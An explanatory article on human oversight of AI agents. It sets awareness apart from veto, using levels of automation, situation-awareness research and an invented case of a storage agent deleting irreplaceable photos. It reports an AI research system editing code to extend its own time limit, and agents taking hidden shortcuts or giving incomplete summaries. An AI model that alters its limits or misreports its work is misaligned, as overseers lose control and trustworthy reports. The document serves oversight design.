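# Awareness and Veto in Human Oversight of Autonomous Agents

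## Autonomous agents and the tools people use to oversee them

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders, with little step-by-step direction from a person. In human oversight, a person called the overseer supervises the agent and is responsible for what it does. The overseer may be the user who set the task or someone else, such as an administrator at the user's company.

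Oversight combines awareness, which is the overseer's actual understanding of what the agent has done, is doing and will do next, with veto, which is the power to keep a particular action from taking effect. People who build, regulate and use agents often treat the two as one, partly because a single dialog box that shows the agent's next command beside a button to refuse it can seem to provide both. Official definitions also combine them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Monitoring and evaluating depend on awareness, but intervening depends on some power over the system, which a person can have without awareness.

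### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. By itself, the model can only write. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, small programs that read a file, search the web, send an email or run a command. Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent", but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses one that is easy to apply: an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions.

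The user gives the model a goal, and the model works out a plan. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies details such as which file to read or whom to email. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model reads the result, adjusts its plan if necessary, and either makes another call or gives its final answer.

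Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They divide the work into sessions, requests and steps. A session is the whole interaction, during which the agent accumulates everything it has read and done. A request is a task the user gives the agent within a session, such as repairing a failing test. The agent resolves each request in steps, each consisting of one run of the model and any tool calls it produces. The user starts only the first step of a request, and tool results start the rest. An average session contained about 9 steps started by the user and 74 started by tool results.

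The harness also limits this loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, lists the usual limits as a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout. Oversight also happens in the harness, which can hold a call until a person approves it or log every call to a file, though the model can work without either.

### Where a person can come in

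A person can oversee an agent at four points. Before the task, the overseer sets the goal, decides which tools and files the agent may use, and sometimes approves a plan. Before an action, the overseer can allow or refuse a particular tool call while the harness holds it. During the run, the overseer can watch, correct or interrupt the agent. Corrections arrive with a delay. In the two products that Zhu and colleagues studied, a message sent while the agent is busy reaches the model with the next tool result. After the run, the overseer can inspect what the agent produced, reconstruct how it got there, and fix what can still be fixed.

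*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that each of these positions gives the person different information and imposes a different delay and workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan, for example, cannot catch a wrong detail in a low-level call that the agent has yet to write.

The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before a system's output takes effect. This reasoning fits the systems the EDPS mostly has in mind, which make one decision at a time, such as on a benefit claim or a loan. An agent takes many small actions, and many of them take effect as soon as the harness carries them out. A person watching in real time may therefore see an action too late to stop it.

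### Five devices for overseeing an agent

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. This gives the person a veto over that one action but does not ensure that they understand what the action will do.

A stop control is any means of pausing, interrupting or shutting down an agent that is already acting. It does not reverse actions that have taken effect, and its ability to prevent further ones is limited. *Agent Loop*, documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a stop button that sets a signal. The agent checks for this signal while the model is producing its response and again just before a tool runs. If the signal is set, the agent skips any tool calls that are waiting, but neither check stops a tool that has already started.

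A notification is a message about one event, which the system sends to the overseer while the agent keeps working. It can alert the overseer to the event but cannot block it. Zhou and colleagues describe how operators set up notifications with hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when the agent takes a certain action, such as writing a file.

An audit log is a record of an agent's actions, stored for later inspection. It does not alert anyone to them. Claude Code and Codex both keep one by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, it contains the user's messages, every tool call with its exact details, every result and the time of each event. It also contains the model's reasoning, but this is encrypted, so a reader can see what the agent did more easily than why.

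A digest summarizes many actions for the overseer, either periodically or at the end of a task. The overseer can read about a long run quickly, but the digest may leave out the one action that mattered.

Only approval prompts and stop controls let a person block what an agent does, while notifications, logs and digests inform the person. Developers can adjust these two kinds of tools separately, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model from November 2026, lists approvals, progress updates and final reports as distinct topics.

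Increasingly, an automated check, often a second AI model, allows or blocks each of an agent's actions in place of a person. In August 2026 Anthropic made one such check, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that developers had faced dozens or hundreds of security prompts a day and approved nearly all of them. Claude Code now returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Software therefore exercises most of the veto, and people have also lost a chance to notice what the agent is doing, since even a carelessly read prompt put the action in front of them.

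### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Writers on AI policy usually describe these arrangements as having a human either in the loop or on the loop. A system with a human in the loop cannot finish its work without that person's contribution, while a system with a human on the loop runs by itself under the supervision of someone who can step in. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, treats this as a difference in kind: the person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, while the person on the loop is outside it but can prevent, change or override its output. By that definition, a user who must answer an approval prompt is in the loop, and a user who has a stop button is on the loop.

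Usage is looser than this. The reference page *Human Agency and Oversight* defines "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision, which a person could have without ever using it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three separate traditions. The human's role is to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise consequential acts in the debate on autonomous weapons, and to supply feedback for training the system in machine learning. Other writers have added "out of the loop", "over the loop" and "in command", and a ten-level scale of automation from the 1970s makes even finer distinctions.

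"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position in a chain of causes, not what the person knows. A user who repeatedly clicks "allow" without reading is in the loop, and an operator who has fallen asleep beside a working stop button is on it. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, applies the military term "over the loop" to an operator with only strategic oversight, who may be less able to step in or may know too little to judge when to do so. This term does concern knowledge, but not helpfully, because it covers both people who understand the situation but cannot act and people who can act but do not understand it.

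The same ambiguity affects statistics. Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that 73% of the tool calls made through its public API appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but the estimate does not measure what those people understood. Mitchell and colleagues argue that putting a human in the loop is no real solution unless that person can "independently see into the loop".

### How much there is to oversee

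Most uses of agents are still small. In Anthropic's data from around the start of 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The number of tool calls is similarly skewed. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median was 25, but one session in ten exceeded 176 and one in a hundred exceeded 1,438. The median is higher for hard tasks. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026) tested agents on a specialised kind of programming, and the three strongest models made a median of 66 to 92 tool calls per session.

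Long unattended runs have become ordinary for some users. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports for Anthropic that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than under the previous default. An engineer Vorwerck interviewed at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. During the day, the same engineer runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks them when necessary.

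*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of Codex in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once during the week studied. Across all users, more than 10% ran three or more at once at some point each week, and among OpenAI's own staff nearly 29% ran five or more. The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. OpenAI's staff are not typical, as the paper acknowledges, because they know the models well and face no limits on use, but they are a reasonable guide to where heavy use is heading.

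*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with no researcher steering them. No person could have kept up with every action, but software checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed each action offline.

Nearly all of what agents do is harmless. Anthropic used a model to classify almost a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, someone overseeing a run of 400 calls would have to find about three irreversible actions. The rate will vary by job, and will be higher for a job that consists of deleting things.

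### An invented case: the storage bill

Suppose the owner of a small surveying firm wants to spend less on cloud storage. One evening the owner gives an agent access to the firm's account, tells it to cut the bill by morning, and goes to bed. Overnight the agent makes 400 tool calls, most of which list folders, look up file sizes and compare names. It then deletes the files it takes to be duplicates, and does so permanently because files in the recycle bin still count towards the bill.

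The agent judges duplicates by file name alone. Two folders hold photographs of different sites, but both contain files called IMG_0001, IMG_0002 and so on, because the firm's camera restarts its numbering for every job. The agent deletes one of the folders, which was the only copy of its photographs. In the morning the bill is lower, and the agent reports in a short summary that the duplicates are gone.

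At bedtime, the owner knew the agent's goal but not how it would test for duplicates, because the agent chose the test only once it was running. During the night, the owner knew nothing about what the agent was doing. By morning, the audit log held every call, including the comparisons by name, so the owner could have found out exactly what had happened, but hours too late to save the photographs.

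Depending on the settings, the owner could have blocked quite a lot. The owner could have ruled out permanent deletion before the task began, and a stop button was available all night. An approval prompt before each deletion would have kept the folder safe until the owner woke up and answered it. But if that prompt had described the folder as a duplicate, the owner would have had no apparent reason to refuse, despite being fully able to.

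## The difference between being informed and being able to block

The most widely cited description of how people and computers share work puts being informed and being able to block on a single scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms, describes ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Later writers usually quote the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The table below paraphrases the levels, with separate columns for blocking and information.

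| Level | What the computer does | Can the person block the action? | What does the person learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The person decides and acts | Whatever the person finds out |
| 2 | Offers every option | Yes, by choosing | The options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Yes, by choosing | The remaining options |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Yes, by not taking it up | The suggestion |
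| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Yes, by withholding approval | The suggestion |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Yes, until the time runs out | The planned action |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | No | What it did |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | No | What it did, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | No | What it chooses to report |
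| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | No | Nothing |

At levels 5 and 6, the person can block an action. At levels 7 to 9 they cannot, and the levels differ only in the information the person receives. The scale counts the loss of a veto between levels 6 and 7 as one step of automation, the same as the loss of a message between levels 7 and 8.

Some common arrangements fit the scale poorly. An approval prompt that shows an unreadable command belongs at level 5, but the person answering it may understand less than someone at level 7 who gets a clear report afterwards. Another agent may act without asking but show each step on screen and stop when the user presses a key. Its user learns of each action, as at level 7, but can still block the next one. A single agent can also work at several levels within a session, for example by reading files silently, reporting its edits and waiting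 for approval before it deletes anything.

### What the critics object to

According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for designers. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

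In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues criticize a family of methods for dividing work between people and machines, including supervisory control and adjustable autonomy, because all of them use levels of autonomy both to measure a machine's performance and to decide who does what. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other to do their part. The designer asks what the person must be able to see and change at each point in the job, rather than how much of the job the machine has taken over.

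Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing human control and automation on a single line, because every gain in automation then appears as a loss of human control. He finds the same assumption in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control. A surgical robot can be high on both, since it is heavily automated and lets the surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, and playing the piano is the reverse.

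This removes the false trade-off, but awareness still has no separate axis. A driver with a hand on the wheel has the same controls whether or not they are watching the road. Distinguishing these two cases requires a second pair of axes.

### Two definitions and four combinations

An overseer is aware of an action to the extent that they correctly understand what the agent is doing and what will follow from it. They may become aware before, during or after the action. An overseer who receives a message about an action must still notice the message, understand it and work out what it implies before they are aware of the action. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley distinguished these as the three levels of situation awareness.

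An overseer has a veto over an action if they could keep it from taking effect with the time, permissions and skills they have, even if they never do so. They have no veto if the system ignores their refusal or if they don't know the control exists. Having a veto therefore requires knowing how to refuse, but it doesn't require knowing whether to refuse, which is part of awareness.

An overseer can be informed, able to block, both, or neither. Two of the cases below come from *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

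| | Able to block | Unable to block |
|---|---|---|
| **Informed** | A biologist checks a plot of a fly's leg movements before an agent labels the data | A laboratory learns after a run that an agent used one fly to stand for the whole group |
| **Uninformed** | A driver who could brake is not watching the road (Tesla, 2016) | Pilots face a system that is missing from their manual (Boeing 737 MAX, 2018) |

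In the first case, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a plot of the two front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines did not alternate, Ryo could see that something had gone wrong before the agent committed to its labels. But Ryo's awareness was partial, because the plot would still look right if the agent shifted every label by one video frame. Such a shift easily happens when data moves between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers.

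The second task was to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. They could still reject the result, but it was too late to stop the run. Learning about a problem too late to block it can still be useful where people can undo the damage. Shneiderman gives the example of sudden market crashes set off by trading algorithms, which market managers can often repair if they have adequate logs of the trades.

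A Tesla driver died in 2016 when his car, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The brake pedal worked throughout, so the driver could have overridden the system. Shneiderman argues that the name "Autopilot" suggested more capability than the car had, and that the design let drivers ignore warnings about inattention.

The 737 MAX is harder to classify. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Before the first of the two crashes, pilots technically had a veto because the cockpit contained a means of override. They had none in practice, because Boeing had neither described MCAS in the manual nor trained them to override it. The same cell of the table also includes devices that nobody would want to change, such as airbags, which have to act faster than a person can.

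Each cell describes one person's position towards one action at one time, and that position can change. Overnight, the owner of the surveying firm could have blocked the action but didn't know about it, and by morning the owner could be told about it but it was too late to block anything.

### Management by consent and management by exception

Level 5 is an example of management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person agrees, as with an approval prompt. Level 6 is an example of management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person objects. A stop control on a running agent works this way, since the agent carries on until someone intervenes.

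Consent and exception both give the overseer a veto, but they differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. An overseer who is asleep, busy or confused holds up the work under consent but lets it through under exception. Consent is therefore the safer default for an action that nobody can reverse, but it causes needless delay when an action hardly matters.

Consent and exception also require different kinds of awareness. Under consent, the machine brings each case to the overseer, who has to judge it but not find it. Under exception, the overseer has to notice unprompted that something is wrong, and early enough to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) holds that meaningful oversight requires both real-time monitoring and the power to override, and points out how hard this is when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents.

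Products can combine management by exception with management by consent. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent proceeds unless an automated check or the user stops it. When the check has blocked enough actions, the product goes back to asking the user for consent.

### Four frameworks that separate knowledge from power

Several recent frameworks make a similar distinction, though they do not all draw it in the same place. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs for that. They arrive at four conditions:

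- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and what each possible intervention would bring about.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

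Causal power corresponds closely to veto, and epistemic access to awareness. Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge to reduce the risk, not perfect knowledge. They rule out the "mere observer", who can only watch harm happen, and the person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An overseer with both awareness and veto can still fail for lack of self-control or fitting intentions. An overseer whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks self-control in this sense, and an employee who stands to gain from a harmful action may lack only the right intentions.

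Being informed and being able to act are separate in principle, but people may not experience them separately. In an experiment involving a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than participants who had one. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Overseers' reports of how well informed they were may therefore partly reflect how much they could do.

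*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the distinction as one between two processes, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds if the overseer is able to act and a suitable action is feasible at that moment. The paper counts situation awareness among the things that make an overseer able to act. This is reasonable for assessing a whole system of oversight, but it makes it harder to describe the Tesla driver, who had the means to stop the car but saw no reason to.

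*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight mainly by timing. It defines control as operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and governance. An approval prompt therefore counts as control, even though it also informs, and a review of an audit log counts as oversight. All oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and oversight meant to prevent them also requires control. An alert about an anomaly, for instance, can help prevent a failure only if the person who receives it can intervene.

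Passi and Singh name four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge is a general understanding of what an agent can do and how it tends to fail, while observation is seeing what it does in a particular run. Control means setting limits and permissions, and intervention means stepping in to stop or fix something. In the case of the storage bill, knowledge would have included knowing that agents take shortcuts such as matching file names, and observation would have meant seeing the agent do so. The owner could have used control to forbid permanent deletion, or intervened by stopping the run before the agent reached the photographs.

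Builders of the agents that Passi and Singh have observed emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" and explained that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it, both of which are kinds of veto.

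For someone overseeing an agent, Passi and Singh's scheme has an advantage over the other three because it separates what a person can learn in advance from what they can learn only during the run. An agent chooses many of its methods after the user hands over the task, so even an expert on agents has to look at the particular run. Manheim and Homewood's division by time better suits an organisation that must document which risks it prevents and which it only reviews.

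### Four borderline cases

A veto that lapses after 30 seconds is level 6. The veto is real only if the overseer could realistically receive the message, understand it and respond in that time. If working out what a command does takes a minute, they can refuse it but can't first find out whether they should. If they are asleep, the window is useless. These problems arise because the action runs when the countdown ends. If it instead expired unless someone approved it within 30 seconds, this would be management by consent with a deadline. The task would be delayed if the overseer were asleep, but no files would be lost.

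Suppose the owner sets a standing rule against all deletions at bedtime, and overnight the harness blocks 60 of them without the owner's knowledge. The owner had a veto over each deletion and exercised it in advance on the whole class. Manheim and Homewood would call this control, and so would Passi and Singh. But the owner gave up the chance to treat one deletion differently from another.

An overseer may know about a problem but have to ask someone else to act. Suppose a night-shift employee sees an agent sending wrong invoices, but only an administrator, who doesn't yet know about them, can stop it. The employee has awareness but no veto, so the invoices will be blocked only if the administrator gets the message, believes it and acts in time. Gaube and colleagues allow for such handovers, in which an overseer who cannot deal with a risk flags it to another layer of the organisation. But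 when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

An approver who clicks "allow" on every prompt without reading it has a veto, because clicking "refuse" would work, but has almost no awareness. Someone appointed by an organisation to tick a box, in a process that was never built to respect their judgement, is in a different position. Manheim and Homewood describe this second arrangement as a veneer of human oversight on an automated process. The two can look identical from outside, since the record shows a human approval for every action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, and whether the system recovers, instead of checking that an approval prompt exists.

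### Why a veto needs awareness

Passi and Singh write that a pause button is no help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. The reasoning behind this claim has five premises:

1. The purpose of a veto is to prevent harmful actions while letting useful ones go ahead.
2. A veto achieves this only through the overseer's choice of which actions to refuse.
3. Those choices are better than a fixed rule only if the overseer refuses harmful actions at a higher rate than harmless ones.
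4. An overseer can do that reliably only if they can tell the two apart before the action takes effect.
5. To tell them apart, the overseer needs some awareness of the particular action.

It follows that without awareness, a veto over individual actions is worth no more than a fixed rule.

A little arithmetic makes the third premise clearer. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through, and *c* the cost of refusing a harmless one. If the overseer refuses a fraction *h* of the harmful actions and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the average cost per action is

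*p*(1 − *h*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*fc*.

An overseer who cannot tell the two kinds apart refuses both at the same rate, *r*, and the loss becomes *p*(1 − *r*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*rc*. This loss is linear in *r*, so it is lowest at *r* = 0 or *r* = 1. The best an uninformed overseer can do is allow everything if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*, or refuse everything if it is more, and software could do either without a person.

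Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions. Two of them would each destroy files worth $200, and refusing any of the other 98 wastes $10. Allowing everything costs $400, refusing everything costs $980, and refusing half at random costs $690 on average. An overseer who opens the folders, catches both bad deletions and wrongly refuses five good ones reduces the cost to $50. If the overseer catches only one bad deletion and makes the same five mistakes, the cost is $250, still lower than under any fixed rule. These figures leave out the overseer's time, which is substantial if there are thousands of deletions to check.

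The first premise is disputable because a veto can serve other purposes, such as making clear who is accountable. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may have aims other than reducing risk. The fourth premise depends on timing as well as knowledge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop does not provide meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. It also calls for an independent basis for judgement. The owner of the surveying firm would have needed one, because a prompt that described the folder as a duplicate would only have repeated the agent's mistake.

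The fifth premise seems to fail when an overseer relies on a warning. If a colleague shouts "stop it", the overseer can usefully press the button without understanding why. But the warning is itself information about the particular case, and it comes from the colleague's awareness. If the warning comes from software and the overseer always obeys it, the overseer adds nothing, and the software might as well block the action directly.

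A veto can also be valuable before the overseer knows anything, because an approval prompt that waits indefinitely delays the action while they investigate. Its value depends on what the overseer could find out before answering, rather than what they already know when the prompt appears. This is another advantage of consent over a 30-second window.

### The objection from blanket prohibitions

Some prohibitions work well even when nobody knows about the particular case. Shneiderman describes several that engineers have built into machines. A jet's reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F. Train control systems prevent drivers from taking curves too fast. These safeguards are more reliable because none of them depends on a person paying attention.

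The objection is correct, and it limits the argument to vetoes that a person exercises case by case. A blanket prohibition is the policy of refusing everything in the arithmetic above, and it is the right policy when the harm is serious enough or refusing costs little enough. If each lost folder had been worth $2,000 instead of $200, allowing all 100 deletions would have cost $4,000, and a ban would have been a much better rule.

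Blanket prohibitions still require a more general awareness, because somebody has to know beforehand which type of action is dangerous and how to define it. Manheim and Homewood argue that fixed limits are sufficient without human oversight only if designers can formally describe the system and every scenario in which the limits must apply. Engineers can do this for a fuel-injection pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. An agent's user often cannot, because they delegated the task to let the agent find its own way of doing it. The owner who wanted a smaller storage bill could have banned permanent deletion, but files in the recycle bin still counted towards the bill, so the agent could have saved little until someone had looked through them.

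The agent may also find a way around the limit. Passi and Singh report that Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, with a cap on how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the cap, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it, and whoever writes it has to foresee other ways to get the same result. For instance, a ban on deleting files does not stop an agent from overwriting them with empty ones.

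## What it takes to be aware of what an agent is doing

The owner of the surveying firm could have watched all 400 of the agent's tool calls that night and still lost the photographs. A person can see a command to delete a folder without knowing that the folder holds the only copy. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been measuring this gap between seeing and understanding for decades, mostly among pilots, air traffic controllers and power-plant operators.

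### Three levels of situation awareness

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

For the owner, perception would have meant noticing that two folders contained files with the same names and that the agent was about to permanently delete one of the folders. The audit log contained both facts.

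Comprehension would have meant realising that the matching names did not prove the folder was a duplicate. The owner knew how the firm's camera numbers its files, but the agent did not, and this information was not in the log. Someone outside the firm, even an expert on agents, might well have read the same log and accepted the folder as a duplicate.

Projection would have meant realizing that the agent would apply the same test to any other folders with matching names, and that its mistakes could not be undone. An owner who realized this at 1 a.m. would have had a reason to stop the whole run instead of refusing only one deletion.

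Each level depends on the one before it but doesn't guarantee the next. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on what operators can take in and interpret. A long agent run strains both, because an operator may have to connect a folder listing from early in the night with a deletion three hours later to understand what the agent is doing.

### Measuring what a person knows

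Asking people how well they understood a situation is a poor way to measure their awareness, because they cannot report what they failed to notice. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* examined a more direct method, which interrupts a simulation to ask the operator what is going on. Two studies indicated that the interruptions did not disturb people's normal behaviour.

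*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* describes the best-known version. The experimenter freezes the simulation at random moments, asks what the person believes is happening, and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. Freezing the simulation reduces the reliance on memory, since people questioned afterwards tend to reconstruct and overgeneralise. The random timing also makes it hard for them to prepare.

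The same method could work for an agent's overseer. The harness would hold the next tool call, the screen would go blank, and the overseer would answer questions like those below. These examples assume the owner is awake and watching just after the agent has deleted the photographs.

| Level | Question for the owner | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which folder did the agent delete last? | One site's photographs |
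| Perception | Is that folder in the recycle bin? | No |
| Comprehension | How does the agent decide that two files are duplicates? | It compares their names |
| Comprehension | Did the two folders hold the same photographs? | No, the camera reuses its numbers |
| Projection | What will the agent do if it finds two more folders with matching file names? | Delete one of them |
| Projection | If you stop the agent now, what will still be missing in the morning? | Everything it has already deleted |

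Scoring the answers is harder than in a flight simulator because the agent's next step does not exist until the model generates it. The experimenter may have to let the run continue to find out whether a prediction was right. Answers about the agent's reasons are even harder to score. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so in the storage case, the comparisons recorded in the log would be a better basis for scoring than the agent's own explanation.

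### Awareness of the machine itself

Some of these questions are about the storage account and others about the agent. Researchers at VTT, a Finnish research centre, use the term automation awareness for the part of situation awareness that concerns the machine.

Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen (2013), in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, divide automation awareness into three parts, much as Endsley divides situation awareness. The operator perceives the automation's current status, understands what that status means for the plant's behaviour, and estimates what the automation and the plant will do next. *Assessment of automation awareness* (2015), a later VTT paper, adds the practical standard that the operator must have a good enough picture of the automation to observe, control and anticipate the events it causes.

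A person can have one kind of awareness without the other. If the owner had known how many gigabytes the account shrank overnight, but not which test the agent was using to choose files, the run would have looked like a success.

The VTT researchers built a simulator of a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generator system, including the process, its automation and the operators' displays. In *Automation awareness user interface study* (2014), they reported sessions with 12 workers from the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. Each session included normal and faulty versions of the generators' periodic test, as well as an interview and a questionnaire about automation awareness they had written for the study.

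Three features of the display seemed to help: measurements in digits, graphics that showed each value against the limits at which the automation responds, and trend lines. The researchers concluded that interface quality contributes significantly to automation awareness, alongside the operator's training and experience. These results are preliminary and come from a dozen people, so they are more useful as design suggestions than as proof.

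The helpful features correspond loosely to Endsley's levels. The operator reads the current value from a number, judges what it means by comparing it with a limit, and uses the trend to estimate where it is going. An equivalent display for the storage agent might show how many files it had permanently deleted, how many the owner had expected it to delete, and how quickly the total was rising. The expected number is difficult to supply because, while engineers know a generator's safe limits in advance, the owner had no idea how many duplicates the account contained, which was partly why they had delegated the job.

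### The out-of-the-loop problem

A display helps only if somebody is following it. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, recommends that automated systems keep users informed of their mode, intent, function and output. It also requires designers to give users an active part in the work, because "user awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively".

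*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic short paper about process plants and flight decks, argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs require abilities that the operator used to maintain by doing the work.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Without practice, the expert loses this manual skill and becomes a novice again, but still has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Knowledge also fades, since people most easily recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.

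The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, building up predictions and decisions rather than memorising readings. Someone who has to step in suddenly has not done this preparation. An overseer who returns in the morning to an agent that has run overnight faces a related problem, which an audit log can only partly solve.

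Awareness also requires sustained attention. Vigilance studies found that when very little happens on a source, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Plant managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge's last difficulty would remain even with a perfectly attentive operator. Engineers install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

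Much of this applies to agents. An agent's trace shows more activity than a plant's control panel, but the events worth catching are still rare. Anthropic estimated that fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. An agent can similarly hide a problem if it meets an error and tries another method without reporting the error. However, the monitoring task that Bainbridge called impossible is sometimes possible with agents. The owner, for example, could have told two building sites apart at least as well as the agent could.

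### Two experiments on staying involved

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept.

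One possible explanation is that people stop watching a machine they trust. Another is that the machine gives them different feedback from what they would get by doing the task themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people followed decisions instead of working them out. If they are right, an overseer could read every line of an agent's trace and still understand the situation less well than someone who had to choose the steps.

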